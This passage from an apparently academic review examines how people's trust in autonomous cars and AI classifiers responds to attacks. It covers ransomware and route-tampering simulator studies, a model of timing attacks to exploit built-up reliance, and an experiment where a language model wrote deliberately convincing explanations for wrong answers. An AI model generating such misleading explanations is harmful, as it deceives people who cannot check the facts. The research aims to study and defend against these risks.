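Trust fell from slightly above the middle of the scale to slightly below it. The covert route change caused most of this drop, and the much more obvious ransomware message lowered trust by only another 0.17 points. Perceived safety fell more than trust did, although participants were in a simulator and in no physical danger.

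The passengers rated each ride soon after it ended, so the study doesn't show whether they would have trusted the taxi again a month later. Most were in their twenties, and 80 percent had a master's degree or a doctorate. According to the US surveys, people like them are more comfortable with driverless cars than average, so the ratings may not represent the wider public.

In the earlier study, *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) tested 37 drivers in a simulated car that could drive itself on a motorway. The drivers worked on a word-search puzzle while the car drove. In one condition, the screens failed to show the turn signals as the car overtook. In another, a message on the screen demanded £200 in bitcoin to protect the driver's personal data. The car drove equally well in every condition and never prompted the driver to take over.

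Average trust on the questionnaires did not differ significantly between conditions, but some drivers changed their behaviour. Nobody took control during the normal drive. Six of the 32 drivers with usable data took control after the turn signals failed, and nine of 33 did after the ransom demand. Fewer drivers went back to the puzzle after the ransom demand than after the signal failure. Drivers who took control reported less trust than those who did not.

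Both studies used a ransom demand, but only Alam's found that it lowered average trust on a questionnaire. This may be because Alam's passengers had no steering wheel and the attacker demanded money to let them continue their trip. Payre's drivers could take control at any time or tap a button to pay later, and they could see that the car was still driving properly.

Neither study used an adversarial example. The simulated attackers interfered with the route, the screen or the turn signals, and in the ransomware rides a message announced the attack. A sticker on a sign comes with no such message, so a passenger would see only its effect, such as the car driving past a stop sign or braking on an empty road, and might blame a software fault. A passenger who was looking at a phone when no other car was crossing might notice nothing, and would then trust the car as much as before, even though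 the attack had exposed a serious weakness.

The ransom demand, by contrast, lowered some people's trust, although it did not affect how the simulated car recognised signs or pedestrians. Losing trust may still be reasonable, since an attacker who can access the screen might also be able to access the brakes. But the size of the drop can't be used to predict how people would react to a misread sign.

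### Over-reliance on a car that drives well

In Payre's study, 81 percent of drivers left the car in control when the turn signals failed, and 73 percent did so when the ransom demand appeared. The researchers interpret this as trust in the automated driving despite a fault in a connected feature, but some drivers may have been busy with the screen. Only one of the six drivers who took over when the signals failed reported noticing the fault.

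Leaving the car in control was the better choice in this experiment, because the ransom demand did not affect its driving. Drivers who took over steered less steadily than the automated system, and one crashed about four seconds after the demand appeared. Losing trust can therefore be dangerous in itself if it makes a distracted person grab the wheel at motorway speed.

The same behaviour would have been dangerous if the attack had affected the car's vision. The drivers could not tell from the message alone whether it had, and someone absorbed in a puzzle can't check whether the car has detected a sign. At 50 km/h, a car takes about 3.3 seconds to travel from 60 to 14 metres before a stop sign. That is nearly the whole distance over which a driver could notice the sign and still stop, and a driver could miss all of it during one long look at a phone.

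The study is only moderate evidence of over-reliance on real roads, because the researchers had asked the drivers to do the puzzle and nobody can be hurt in a simulator. Over-reliance does happen outside simulators, as with the Uber operator who was watching a video before the fatal crash in Tempe. Carmakers usually reply to published attacks that the driver can take over, but this reply is weaker for inattentive drivers.

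A driver's own experience encourages inattention. If the car makes a serious mistake on average once every 10,000 miles, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month has about a 55 percent chance of seeing no mistake in six months. To that driver, checking the road would have seemed like wasted effort. The driver would therefore be least attentive when the car made its first mistake, whether or not an attacker caused it.

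Pedestrians may also rely on the cars too much. In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, about one person in five said they would step into the road more readily in front of an approaching self-driving car than one driven by a human. Past riders were about three times as likely as others to say so. This confidence may be justified in ordinary conditions, but a pedestrian who assumes the car will stop relies on its detector, and a more cautious pedestrian would be safer if someone had attacked that detector.

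### Errors that come early and errors that come late

Research on adversarial attacks rarely considers how people respond to them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a public list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025. They filtered the papers by keyword, compared the abstracts with descriptions of six human topics, such as trust, and read the most likely candidates. Only nine papers dealt meaningfully with those topics. The method would miss a paper that mentions people only in its main text, such as the study of false traffic signs in which 121 people judged the posters. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be less than 1 percent of the papers.

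Fan and colleagues argue that this neglect hides an important effect. People trust an AI system more when it performs well and less after they notice a mistake. An attack that causes an obvious error makes the next attack less likely to succeed, because the user stops relying on the system. If an attacker waits until the system has built up a good record, the user may no longer be checking it.

They express this as a reliance score R, which changes after every decision:

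new R = α × old R + (1 − α) × D

Here D measures how well the system seemed to do on the latest decision, and α is the weight given to the past. The user accepts the system's answer if R is at or above a threshold and otherwise decides alone. Fan and colleagues assume that the attack never deceives the user directly and that the attacker knows how the user's reliance works.

Their simulation assumes error rates of 10 percent for the human and 20 percent for the AI model. If an attack always makes the model wrong, their formulas give the following results for a series of ten decisions.

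| Decisions attacked | Expected wrong decisions out of ten |
|---|---|
| First only | 1.9 |
| Last only | 2.8 |
| First two | 1.9 |
| Last two | 2.7 |
| First and last, with the user relying on the model again from the fifth decision | 3.3 |

Two attacks at the end do slightly less damage than one, because the first makes the user take over before the second. Spreading the attacks out does the most damage, because the user has time to regain trust between them.

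A late attack does more damage than an early one only because the user is assumed to be more accurate than the model. A single attack succeeds whether it comes first or last, since the user begins by trusting the model. After an early attack, the user makes the other nine decisions alone, and so makes fewer errors than the model would. If the model were more accurate than the user, an early attack would do more harm, because the user would stop following good advice. The best face matchers may well be more accurate than their users.

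The result also depends on how quickly people forgive errors. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, the user's reliance starts at 0.9, and an error scores zero. If α is 0.2, the error lowers reliance to 0.18 and the user takes over. One perfect decision by the model then raises it to 0.84, so the user returns. In that case, a single early attack would lead to about 2.7 wrong decisions out of ten, almost the same as a late one. If α is 0.8, the error lowers reliance only to 0.72, so the user never takes over. Fan and colleagues use a low α in their calculations and 0.8 in their simulation, and only an experiment could show which is closer to how people behave.

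Their support therefore comes from a simulation built on plausible assumptions, with no real users. The general idea still fits some jobs well. A clerk who checks face matches all day and has seen hundreds of correct ones may glance at the next pair for only a second. But Fan and colleagues point out that a driver who did not see the altered stop sign may still notice that the car is accelerating when it should be slowing down.

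### Whether warnings calibrate trust

A warning could keep a user's trust at the right level by showing when the system is likely to be wrong. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested this with an image classifier that indicated whether it needed help on each of 50 images. The participant had five seconds per image to decide whether to supply the label instead. The team lost points if the participant overruled a correct label or let a wrong one through, so the score penalised both too little and too much reliance.

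Each participant worked with two versions of the classifier. Both labelled 80 percent of the images correctly, but they calculated confidence differently. One used the ordinary score for the winning category, and the other used a separate network trained to predict whether the label was correct. In the first round, participants reported about 34 percent more trust in the second version. Overall, the paper reports about 40 percent more trust and 5 percent better team performance.

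The extra trust was at least partly justified. At 80 percent accuracy, about ten of the 50 labels are wrong. A classifier that flags only those ten lets its partner correct every mistake, while an equally accurate one that flags labels at random wastes the partner's time and lets most mistakes through. An earlier study that Warmsley and colleagues used as a model for their own displayed ordinary confidence scores and found no increase in trust, which suggests that showing confidence helps only if the scores are reliable.

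The evidence is thin because each of the two rounds had only eight participants, recruited at the laboratory that ran the study. The images also clearly showed things like ships and dogs, so a person could easily spot a wrong label. A border officer comparing two similar faces would find it harder to check the system's answer.

No one tried to deceive the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the second network might be able to fool it too. The warning system would then do harm, because users who had learned to step in only when asked would not do so for the attacked image.

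A car's warning also has to arrive in time. People can label a photograph in five seconds, but in several of the Tesla crashes in poor visibility, the software gave no warning or warned the driver only just before impact. Keeping drivers informed may still preserve their trust after ordinary faults. Payre and colleagues cite *The More You Know*, the study of highly automated driving, as finding that trust fell after malfunctions when the system gave drivers little information about what it was doing.

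### Whether explanations calibrate trust

A persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer look right, although an explanation seems to offer more than a warning because the user can judge the reasons for an answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested this on more than 200 people who made decisions with the help of a language model. Some recommendations were correct and came with an honest explanation. For the wrong ones, the researchers had the model write an explanation designed to make them convincing.

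The participants trusted the wrong answers almost as much as the right ones. The most effective misleading explanations sounded like an expert, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. They worked best on harder questions and in fields such as medicine and business, where people often can't check the facts themselves. Younger and less educated participants were more easily misled, as were people who already trusted AI.

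In this experiment, trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation that came with it and carried over little from one task to the next. This fits poorly with the earlier simulation, in which one visible error makes the user abandon the system. Trust did fall gradually when users repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and it recovered after a run of honest ones, so the results still support a weaker version of the idea that users have a slowly changing level of trust.

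The participants were reading text, not riding in cars or checking faces, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The same mechanism could still operate in cars that use vision-language models. If a sticker causes such a model to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the model may generate the explanation that the car is continuing because the limit is 45. The passenger would then get a fluent, sensible reason for a dangerous mistake, even though no attacker tampered with the explanation.

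Explanations are more useful when the user can compare them with something the attack did not affect. A passenger who can see the road could notice that the screen names a different sign from the one outside. In a police search, a display that prompted the officer to check the suspect's height or alibi would probably calibrate trust better than a more detailed explanation of the match.
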